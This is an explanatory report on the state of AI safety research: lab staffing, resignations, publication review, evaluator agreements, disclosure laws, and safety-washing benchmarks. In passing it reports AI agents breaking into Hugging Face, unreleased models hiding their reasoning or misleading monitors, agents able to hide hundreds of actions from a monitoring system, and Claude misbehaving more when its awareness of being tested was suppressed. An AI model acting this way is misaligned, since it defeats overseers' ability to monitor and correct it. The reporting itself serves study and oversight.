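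Anthropic's list for 2025 includes people from nearly every kind of outside organisation. Evan Hubinger came from MIRI, Fabien Roger from Redwood, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith from the field's largest funder. The last two had not run experiments on models for a living, so a count of technical researchers leaving nonprofits should probably exclude them. Karnofsky, who joined in January 2025, is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his move is poor evidence of a general trend.

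A researcher listed under a company may still work at a university. Arb Research lists Zico Kolter under OpenAI, where he sits on the board, but he is a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The lists also go out of date quickly. Of the 17 people listed under OpenAI, at least three had left by October 2026: Andrea Vallone, who went to Anthropic, David Robinson and Jerry Tworek.

### The end of Superalignment

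The best-known departures are from OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) quotes this near the start of a list of such exits. Leike also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, despite the large share OpenAI had promised it.

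OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, a company co-founder, took charge of its alignment research and then left in August for Anthropic, where he stayed for about six months.

Kokotajlo had already resigned from OpenAI that spring. Miles Brundage left in October. He had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and he said that neither OpenAI nor any of its rivals was ready. Both men worked mainly on governance and policy, so their exits hardly affect a count of technical researchers.

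Moves like Leike's and Schulman's, from OpenAI to Anthropic, kept safety research within the companies. A count of OpenAI's staff alone would show safety research collapsing in 2024, while a count of all three companies might barely change.

### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 two researchers publicly resigned within days of each other. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that an advertising business would come to exploit that information. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that it was hard to let values govern what people there did.

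Sharma led one of Anthropic's many safety teams. Intelligibberish overstated his position by calling him the company's safety lead, and treated his exit as part of a pattern of safety teams disappearing. OpenAI did dissolve another team, Mission Alignment, that month.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention, although he didn't work on safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Newton (2026) reported in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon's post announcing he had quit got 159 million views. Robert O'Callahan then left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) that O'Callahan thought AI was already progressing too fast.

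Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, had worked more closely on safety. He had led the writing of the safety reports for its major models, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), he admitted that quitting OpenAI with a warning had become "something of a cliché". He thought rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. In the same week, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers.

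These exits are good evidence of unhappiness inside the companies, including among people who build the models, but weak evidence that safety research is leaving. Only Sharma clearly ran a technical safety team, and a handful of people is few compared with even McAleese's estimate of 85. Resignations also get more news coverage than ordinary hiring.

### Whether to join

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He took the job even though he thought neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. His choice shows why a company appeals to someone with serious doubts about it, because the rules he helps write go into a product that millions of people use.

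A columnist in Mint complained that one person was the main author of Anthropic's 84-page constitution for Claude, which she took as a sign of how little the company spends on such work. A philosopher choosing where to work could see the same fact as an advantage, because it means a single writer can have an enormous effect. Few outside papers on model values have nearly as much reach.

Companies also have more money and computing power, and usually better access to the models. But as Leike's experience at OpenAI shows, a safety team has to compete with the company's other teams for those resources, and may lose. A researcher weighing an offer may want to ask how much computing power the team actually used last year.

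Another argument for joining is that insiders can change what a company does. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, takes this view in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026). He thinks staff who object, or who quit and speak out, have achieved a lot with modest effort. Many of their colleagues want to do the right thing, and managers fear that good researchers will leave or refuse to join.

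Open dissent among staff has increased. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a revolt at their own companies. Open dissent does not necessarily give staff influence, though. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the company had split into increasingly separate groups, which made it harder to influence the technology's direction. Arab 48 quotes her alongside other former staff who said that companies reward people more for building stronger models than for urging caution.

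Wiblin's argument also depends on people being willing to leave. Employees have much less bargaining power if everyone expects them to stay whatever happens. The public resignations may therefore have given more influence to the researchers who stayed. This is hard to verify, but it would fit the fear that Wiblin describes.

The main drawback of joining a company is the loss of independence. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), an edition of the newsletter Transformer, Celia Ford compared researchers who join companies to regulators who move back and forth between an agency and the industry it oversees. Three economists and two philosophers had just left academic jobs for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ford expected that some subjects would become off limits for such people, and that their opinions would drift towards those of their colleagues without anyone telling them what to think.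 She called people whose views shift in this way "epistemically permeable", a phrase she took from Carlsmith.

Ford conceded that universities also have bad incentives and that company researchers criticise their employers surprisingly openly. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said publicly that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. Mowshowitz is less impressed by this openness, noting that most people who discuss such risks on camera are former employees. He said that culture, and sometimes a lack of permission, discourages current ones, especially at Anthropic. Both can be right, since a researcher may be free to say that AI could kill everyone but much less free to discuss a specific decision by their manager. Researchers would find it difficult to detect the slow drift in opinions that worries Ford, even in themselves.

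The other common objection is that joining a company helps it race. This applies most directly to people like O'Callahan, whose chips would have made AI faster. It is less clear for safety researchers, because it depends on the job. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions also makes the chatbot easier to sell, whereas a test that delays a release slows the company down.

According to Kokotajlo, some company leaders believe that dropping out of the race would make things worse if their competitors carried on. Irving disagreed, telling the same interviewers that a company can reduce risks by its own decisions without waiting for the others. An employee could similarly argue that if they leave, someone less careful will take the job. Larks raises the same question of replaceability about papers.

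The strength of that excuse depends on how easily a company can find someone else, and safety researchers seem to be scarce. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year, but Barnes said it could raise the money it needed and still couldn't find enough people. The Chinese financial site 金融界 took these details from an interview with Business Insider in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). A company that lost an experienced safety researcher would presumably have trouble replacing them too, so leaving might matter more than the people who stay like to think. By the same reasoning, each researcher a company hires is a loss to an organisation like METR, which wants to be several times its present size.

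## Disclosures and testimony about unpublished company work

Staff counts include people whose work never leaves the company, but they don't show what those people found. Arb Research read only public material for its 2025 review and couldn't say how much the lack of unpublished work skewed the results. The earlier reviews and the publication counts have no better way of accounting for that work.

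Unpublished research makes the companies' share of the field look too small only if companies withhold a larger fraction of their work than everyone else does. Suppose the public record contains 20 company papers and 80 from outside, a company share of 20%. If companies release half of their work and outsiders release four fifths, the totals are 40 and 100, and the true company share is about 29%. If both release the same fraction, the true share is 20%. Outsiders also withhold some work. MIRI, for example, has kept most of its results private since 2018.

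Selective release can cause a different error by making company research look better than it is. Suppose a company tries ten safety methods and five of them work. If it publishes four of the successes and one of the failures, readers will see an 80% success rate when the real one is 50%. Universities also have this problem, since journals and conferences prefer positive results, but professors rarely sell the products they test.

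### Safeguards that outsiders can't test together

In his editorial for the 2025 review, Gavin Leech complained that outsiders don't know which layers of safeguards companies combine to protect their models, because "they won't tell us". These layers include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for misuse. Leech wrote that everyone admits each layer is weak. Safety therefore depends on how well the layers work together.

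The combination matters because of a simple piece of probability:

chance that both filters miss an attack = chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the same attacks fool both, 10% get through and the second filter adds nothing. An outsider who knows only that each filter catches 90% of attacks can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

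A tester whose attack on the finished product fails usually can't see which layer of defence stopped it, so outside researchers tend to test methods one at a time or build their own substitute for the system. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works on open models, has tried a few hundred combinations of defences. Leech thought such work was a useful start, but a substitute may fail on different attacks from the real system.

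The companies have described some parts of their systems. Anthropic released details of its process for catching models that sabotage evaluations. OpenAI said that in some recent launches it had used as much as 16% of its total computing power for a model that checks requests and answers against its safety policies. OpenAI often sets strict limits after a launch and relaxes them as it learns which risks are real.

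A full public description would help attackers, which is a good reason not to publish one but doesn't explain withholding the details from everyone. In a note to its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said it was valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outside groups that will keep them confidential. A few trusted testers could measure how the layers fail together and publish only the overall result.

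### Publication review at Google DeepMind

Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding whether and in what form staff may release their research. The best-known account of it is an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

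The new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers, and researchers needed several approvals before they could publish. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or show Gemini, its main model, doing worse than its rivals.

Another researcher, who still worked there, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," as quoted by Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Google's 2017 Transformer paper described the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design.

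DeepMind sometimes blocked papers that revealed weaknesses in other companies' models because it didn't want to look hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Someone close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that it doesn't block papers on security flaws, but gives the affected company time to fix the flaws before it publishes.

DeepMind didn't deny that its rules had changed, and said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests. ITdaily traced the change to the 2023 merger with Google Brain. If so, the change began before the fall in DeepMind's generative AI publications that Strauss and colleagues found between 2023 and 2024.

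The company's reply makes the seven scientists' main claim hard to doubt, even though they are a small fraction of DeepMind's staff. The rules' effect on safety research is much less clear, because the scientists were mostly talking about generative AI in general, and a paper on a new training method has more commercial value than one on, for example, how to tell when a model is lying.

An embargo delays a paper's appearance in a yearly review, while a ban keeps it out permanently. If a company's output grows by 20% a year, a standing six-month embargo lowers the number of papers published each year by about 9%. The drop is larger in the year the embargo starts, when up to half a year's affected papers are pushed into the next edition.

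### Publication review at OpenAI

The most detailed description of OpenAI's review process comes from one former employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. He told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers and blog posts looking for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right.

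He said this also affects which projects researchers choose, since few want to spend months on work they may not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same man, told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be face a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. The account is plausible but hard to check, because the article includes no reply from OpenAI and no example of a paper the company blocked.

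Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, recalled feeling fairly well insulated from the company's commercial side, but suspected that staying insulated would be harder now.

Other former staff have made similar complaints about other subjects. When he left in 2024, Miles Brundage said he had found it difficult to publish on every subject he cared about. eWeek repeated the remark in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Fortune (2024) connected his case to an earlier dispute, in which chief executive Sam Altman had criticised board member Helen Toner over a paper she had co-written at a think tank.

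In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Four people close to the matter said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

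These cases involve economics and Brundage's policy work, not technical safety research. They make it more believable that people at OpenAI review research for its message, but they don't show how often this causes problems for technical safety papers. A study predicting mass unemployment is more likely to make headlines than a paper on a model's internal features.

### What insiders tell people outside

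Outsiders also learn about unpublished work by talking to the people who do it. Those conversations have become riskier since OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's security team suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of being the leaker. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in the press, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost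 OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Korbak said the reason he was given was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Both accounts are in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

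Without the details, an outsider can't judge whether the firings were fair. Either way, the firings could discourage conversation, since other staff may not know which conversations crossed the line. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an obvious grievance, but his request for clear rules on how staff may speak to auditors would be sensible even if OpenAI was right to fire him.

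People inside the companies still talk to reporters. In November 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen sources on tests of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

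The story has many sources for a news report, but it is a poor substitute for a paper. To reproduce the result, a researcher needs to know which tests the companies ran, how often the models misled anyone and what the models had been trained to do. A field review can't include any unpublished write-up of this that the companies may have.

### Why companies hold research back

Companies may keep research private for commercial or security reasons, to protect their reputation, or because nobody has time to write it up. These reasons affect different kinds of work, so it should be possible to tell them apart.

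| Reason | Work most likely to stay private | Evidence that would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Details of how a company builds its models, whether flattering or not | The company publishes once rivals have a similar method |
| Security | Working attacks and weaknesses in safeguards | The company publishes after fixing the problem, or shares the details privately before then |
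| Reputation | Results that make the company or its products look bad, even without technical secrets | Flattering papers with the same amount of technical detail get through |
| Lack of time | Failed experiments and small results | Finished experiments have no draft, and more come out when a short post is enough |

Commercial secrecy best explains DeepMind's embargo, because a technical advantage can lose much of its value in six months. The OpenAI employee's account suggests a concern for reputation. Blocking a paper because it might seem hostile to a competitor would also reflect that concern, though a company could call that decision a security precaution.

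Lack of time is a less discussed reason for not publishing. Hilton described people who expect human-level AI within two years and feel they "can't be standing around writing". In 2023, some safety researchers outside universities told David Krueger they were too busy to publish in the usual places, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Company researchers whose results go straight into the next model have even less need to write a paper.

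The companies' own review records would be the best evidence. An auditor could have specialists rate every paper that staff submitted for review in a year on how much it would help a competitor or an attacker, and on how bad it made the company look. The specialists wouldn't know what the company had decided. If unflattering papers had more trouble getting approved than flattering ones that would help competitors and attackers just as much, reputation would be the most likely explanation. The auditor would also need to ask about projects that staff abandoned or never started, since the review records wouldn't include them.

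No company has released records like these, but the terms on which outside evaluators publish are public and give some idea of what a company will let others say. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested whether criminals could retrain its open model, gpt-oss, for dangerous purposes. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to send its post to OpenAI for review and approval.

The known redactions have been modest, though a right of approval could in principle let a company remove any criticism. Lucas Sato listed the redactions from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 as extra details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of these affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR said that, except where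 noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The terms were tighter for a pilot in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to judge why something was redacted. The summary still revealed serious flaws, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

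In November OpenAI agreed to better terms with Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

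The terms differ between evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce, another nonprofit, can't publish its results on models OpenAI uses only internally. None of these agreements covers papers by OpenAI's own staff, but the rule against hiding unfavourable findings would be a good rule for those papers too.

### System cards and unwelcome findings

The companies publish a lot about their models. By Leech's count, OpenAI's model card for GPT-3 had about 1,000 words, while its system card for GPT-5 had 20,000. He called these documents the main source of information on the companies' safety procedures.

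System cards are an inconsistent source, however. Leech pointed out that the test results don't always come from the released version of the model. Some cards also come out late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, and said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) found a week later that the report still hadn't appeared, and that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Google eventually published its report, but 60 British lawmakers later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

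When companies do publish the cards, they often disclose bad results. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, OpenAI reported how often the models made things up when answering questions about people.

| Model | Correct answers | Made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1, the older model | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

o3 got more questions right than o1, but it also gave false answers about twice as often. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why. A company that published only flattering results could have reported the increase in correct answers and left out the increase in false ones.

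Anthropic has published findings that weaken its own case for its models' safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the model's rate of bad behaviour in some artificial tests rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the limits of the automated tests used to rule out dangerous research abilities, so the company relied partly on a survey of its own staff.

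The result on suppressed awareness is particularly good evidence of openness because outsiders lack the access to Claude's internals needed to find it. OpenAI's publication of o3's error rate is weaker evidence, since users would soon have noticed the mistakes themselves.

Companies also report failures on their research blogs. In March 2025, about a week before the Financial Times article, DeepMind's interpretability team posted that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, had done worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests. The team decided to work on them less. The result was awkward for researchers who had spent years on the tool, but it doesn't contradict the former scientists' account, because it didn't make Gemini look worse than its rivals. A blog makes it easier to publish a small or negative result that might not be worth a full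 paper.

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each let the other publish the results, including unfavourable findings. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found several areas for improvement, including how readily its models cooperated with misuse, and said these mostly matched its existing priorities.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This matters because investigators had relied on its agents' written reasoning to work out what happened at Hugging Face. The Information had claimed on 1 September that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that article "confused", but said he too worried about companies racing to build models that nobody can monitor.

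These examples show that companies publish some bad news, but not what fraction of it, because nobody outside the companies knows how much there is. A company may also be more willing to report a flaw in one model than to publish research suggesting that its whole approach won't work on stronger models.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

By late 2026 the main American disclosure law in force was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect that January. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

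The act legally requires some of the disclosures that companies used to make voluntarily in system cards, but it doesn't require them to publish their safety research. A failed method for detecting deception, for example, could stay private unless the company relied on it when assessing a model's risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and material whose release would threaten security, but protecting their reputation isn't a permitted reason. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

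Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Companies report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't read these reports in full. The act protects staff responsible for managing such risks when they warn the authorities or certain people within the company about a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give the same protection to someone who discusses unpublished research with METR.

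European rules are similar. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had to assess serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code of practice that most large Western developers signed, a company sends a detailed safety report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators may therefore know much more about company safety work than the people who write field reviews.

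New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and Congress could override much of the state legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin thought the bill would undo most of the laws in California, Illinois and New York. After strong criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part overriding state law. The changes Wiblin knew of would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and he didn't mention any that would restore the duty to publish.

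## Safety-washing: the charge and attempts to test it

Even if the companies published everything, people would still disagree about how much of it counts as safety research. Critics accuse them of safety-washing, which means presenting work or conduct as a contribution to safety when it contributes little. If the critics are right, some of the companies' papers and staff shouldn't count towards their share of the field.

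### Where the term came from

In the LessWrong post *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed the term as a counterpart to greenwashing. His main example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. His AI example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate all kinds of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he had read only the company's website.

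The word may be older than his post. One commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 while working on AI ethics.

Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. For example, a company might choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient, say "safety" when it means that a chatbot is polite and unbiased, or show off a safety team that has little power. She worried that people would take jobs at harmful companies by mistake, and that a company with a good enough image would have less reason to reduce the harm it does.

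Some writers have since extended the term to governments. An unfinished draft, *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, applies it to the 2025 Paris AI summit, whose organisers dropped "safety" from the event's name and gave safety one paragraph in the final statement.

### Three complaints under one name

Some critics use "safety-washing" to mean that companies label capability research as safety research. Scholl's software company is an example. A month after Scholl's post, Scott Alexander wrote an essay that became the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022). He imagined a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to the same "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties, and he thought the line between AI safety and AI capabilities was about that blurred. The podcasters Haimes and Krawczuk go further and describe the prominent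 versions of AI safety as branding for better AI systems that their owners can control more closely.

A different complaint is that companies use real safety research as publicity. Chevron's butterflies are real, and so are the researchers on the powerless safety team Vaintrob describes. Other critics add that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. The complaint is hard to test because good research improves a company's image whatever its motives. Some critics therefore give credit only for actions that go against a company's interests, such as supporting a law that would hurt its business.

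People also use the term when companies break commitments. Evidence for this is easier to find, since the commitments are usually public.

The field reviews raise related concerns in their own terms. Larks's replaceability test is close to a test of whether the safety label means anything, and Larsen's worry that Anthropic's research would speed up the development of stronger models is close to the charge of mislabelling. Leech's complaint about undisclosed safeguards is more about whether anyone can check what companies claim.

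A reader of *Beware safety washing* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that any version of the charge is hard to prove. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or inspect how it treats animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so two people can honestly disagree about whether the same research is safety-washing.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggested in the comments on Scholl's post that researchers who claim a paper reduces the risk of catastrophe should fill in a questionnaire explaining how. Another reader feared that this would make safety-washing worse, since people can think of a story about how almost any AI paper reduces risk. Two years later, Hendrycks and his colleagues tried to measure the problem instead.

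### How Ren and colleagues tested safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), which shares its name with Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether common safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything that doesn't improve automatically as models get more capable. If bigger models score better on a safety benchmark just because they are bigger, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

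They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most:

capability score = (weight 1 × score on benchmark 1) + … + (weight 12 × score on benchmark 12)

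This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It was 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, and −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen.

Next they took the same models' scores on a safety benchmark, reversing them where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They compared the two sets of scores with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties, the formula is:

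correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank in the same order on both, except that two neighbours are swapped. The sum of d² is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. The correlation ranges from 100% for identical orders to −100% for opposite orders.

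Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
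| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists computer-generated prompts that try to make it break its rules | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

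By this measure, TruthfulQA, the benchmark from OpenAI and Oxford, is mostly a test of general ability. So are QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers use in experiments on scalable oversight. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, so a company can't improve those scores just by training a bigger model. Overall, about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

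The results were similar when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The correlation was 83.1% for TruthfulQA and −91.1% for the biosecurity test.

Two tests of the same subject can correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social bias with short stories and questions about them. In one version, the story contains the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully, and the correlation with capability is 76.8%. In the other, the story doesn't settle the question, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype, and the correlation is −37.3%. BBQ includes the first version for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported results on it as a measure of safety.

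The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and good Brier scores across language models, and 98.5% across image models. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation for language models fell to 20.1%. A company could therefore report a better Brier score for a new model even if the model's confidence matched its accuracy no more closely than before.

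### What a high correlation doesn't show

A correlation does not show anyone's motives. Ren and colleagues suggested three ways safety-washing can arise, and only one is corporate public relations. Researchers may also describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and people may assume that anything by a famous safety researcher is about safety. That assumption could also affect the field reviews, since Arb Research searched for papers partly by author.

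The work can still be useful when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths will mislead fewer patients, even if it improved only because it got bigger. Ren and colleagues were arguing about where extra research does the most good. If truthfulness will improve anyway, they would rather researchers worked on problems that stay the same or get worse as models grow. A badly designed test can also be unrelated to capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

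The figures compare different models, whereas researchers usually test a new safety method by applying it to one model and measuring the change. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the Brier score works well for that purpose, but they objected that researchers have often dropped such careful comparisons once a benchmark became popular.

The criticism of scalable oversight is the least convincing. A typical experiment tests whether a person or a weaker model can reach the right answer with help from a stronger one. This requires questions that the supervisor can't easily answer alone, which GPQA provides. The experiment measures how well the supervisor does with help, not the stronger model's own GPQA score, so that score's correlation with capability is little evidence of whether the supervision worked.

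More capable models might also do better on safety tests because richer companies do more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly ruled this out by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into assistants. The correlation with capability was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 64.2% for MT-Bench.

The Center for AI Safety also produces benchmarks, so it had a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks helped create WMDP, which came out well, but also ETHICS, which came out badly. The more serious limitation is that all of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended repeating such checks as training methods change.

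They also wanted developers to show that a safety method does something beyond making a model more capable. A 2026 study by Anthropic is a good example. AI agents looked for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, and the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

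A method that raises a safety score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' methods improved safety scores while preserving the model's other abilities. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. This answers the charge of mislabelling better than a comparison between an old model and a new one would. But the company ran the test itself, and agents that are good at alignment research may also be good at making AI more capable.

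### Commitments and the AI Safety Index

Benchmarks can't show whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines this more directly. For the July edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

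The 2025 scores below are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2, and anything below 0.7 is an F.

| Company | July 2025 score | July 2026 score | 2026 grade | Grade for existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
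| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The text of the 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the C in the table is consistent with how FLI rounded the other scores.

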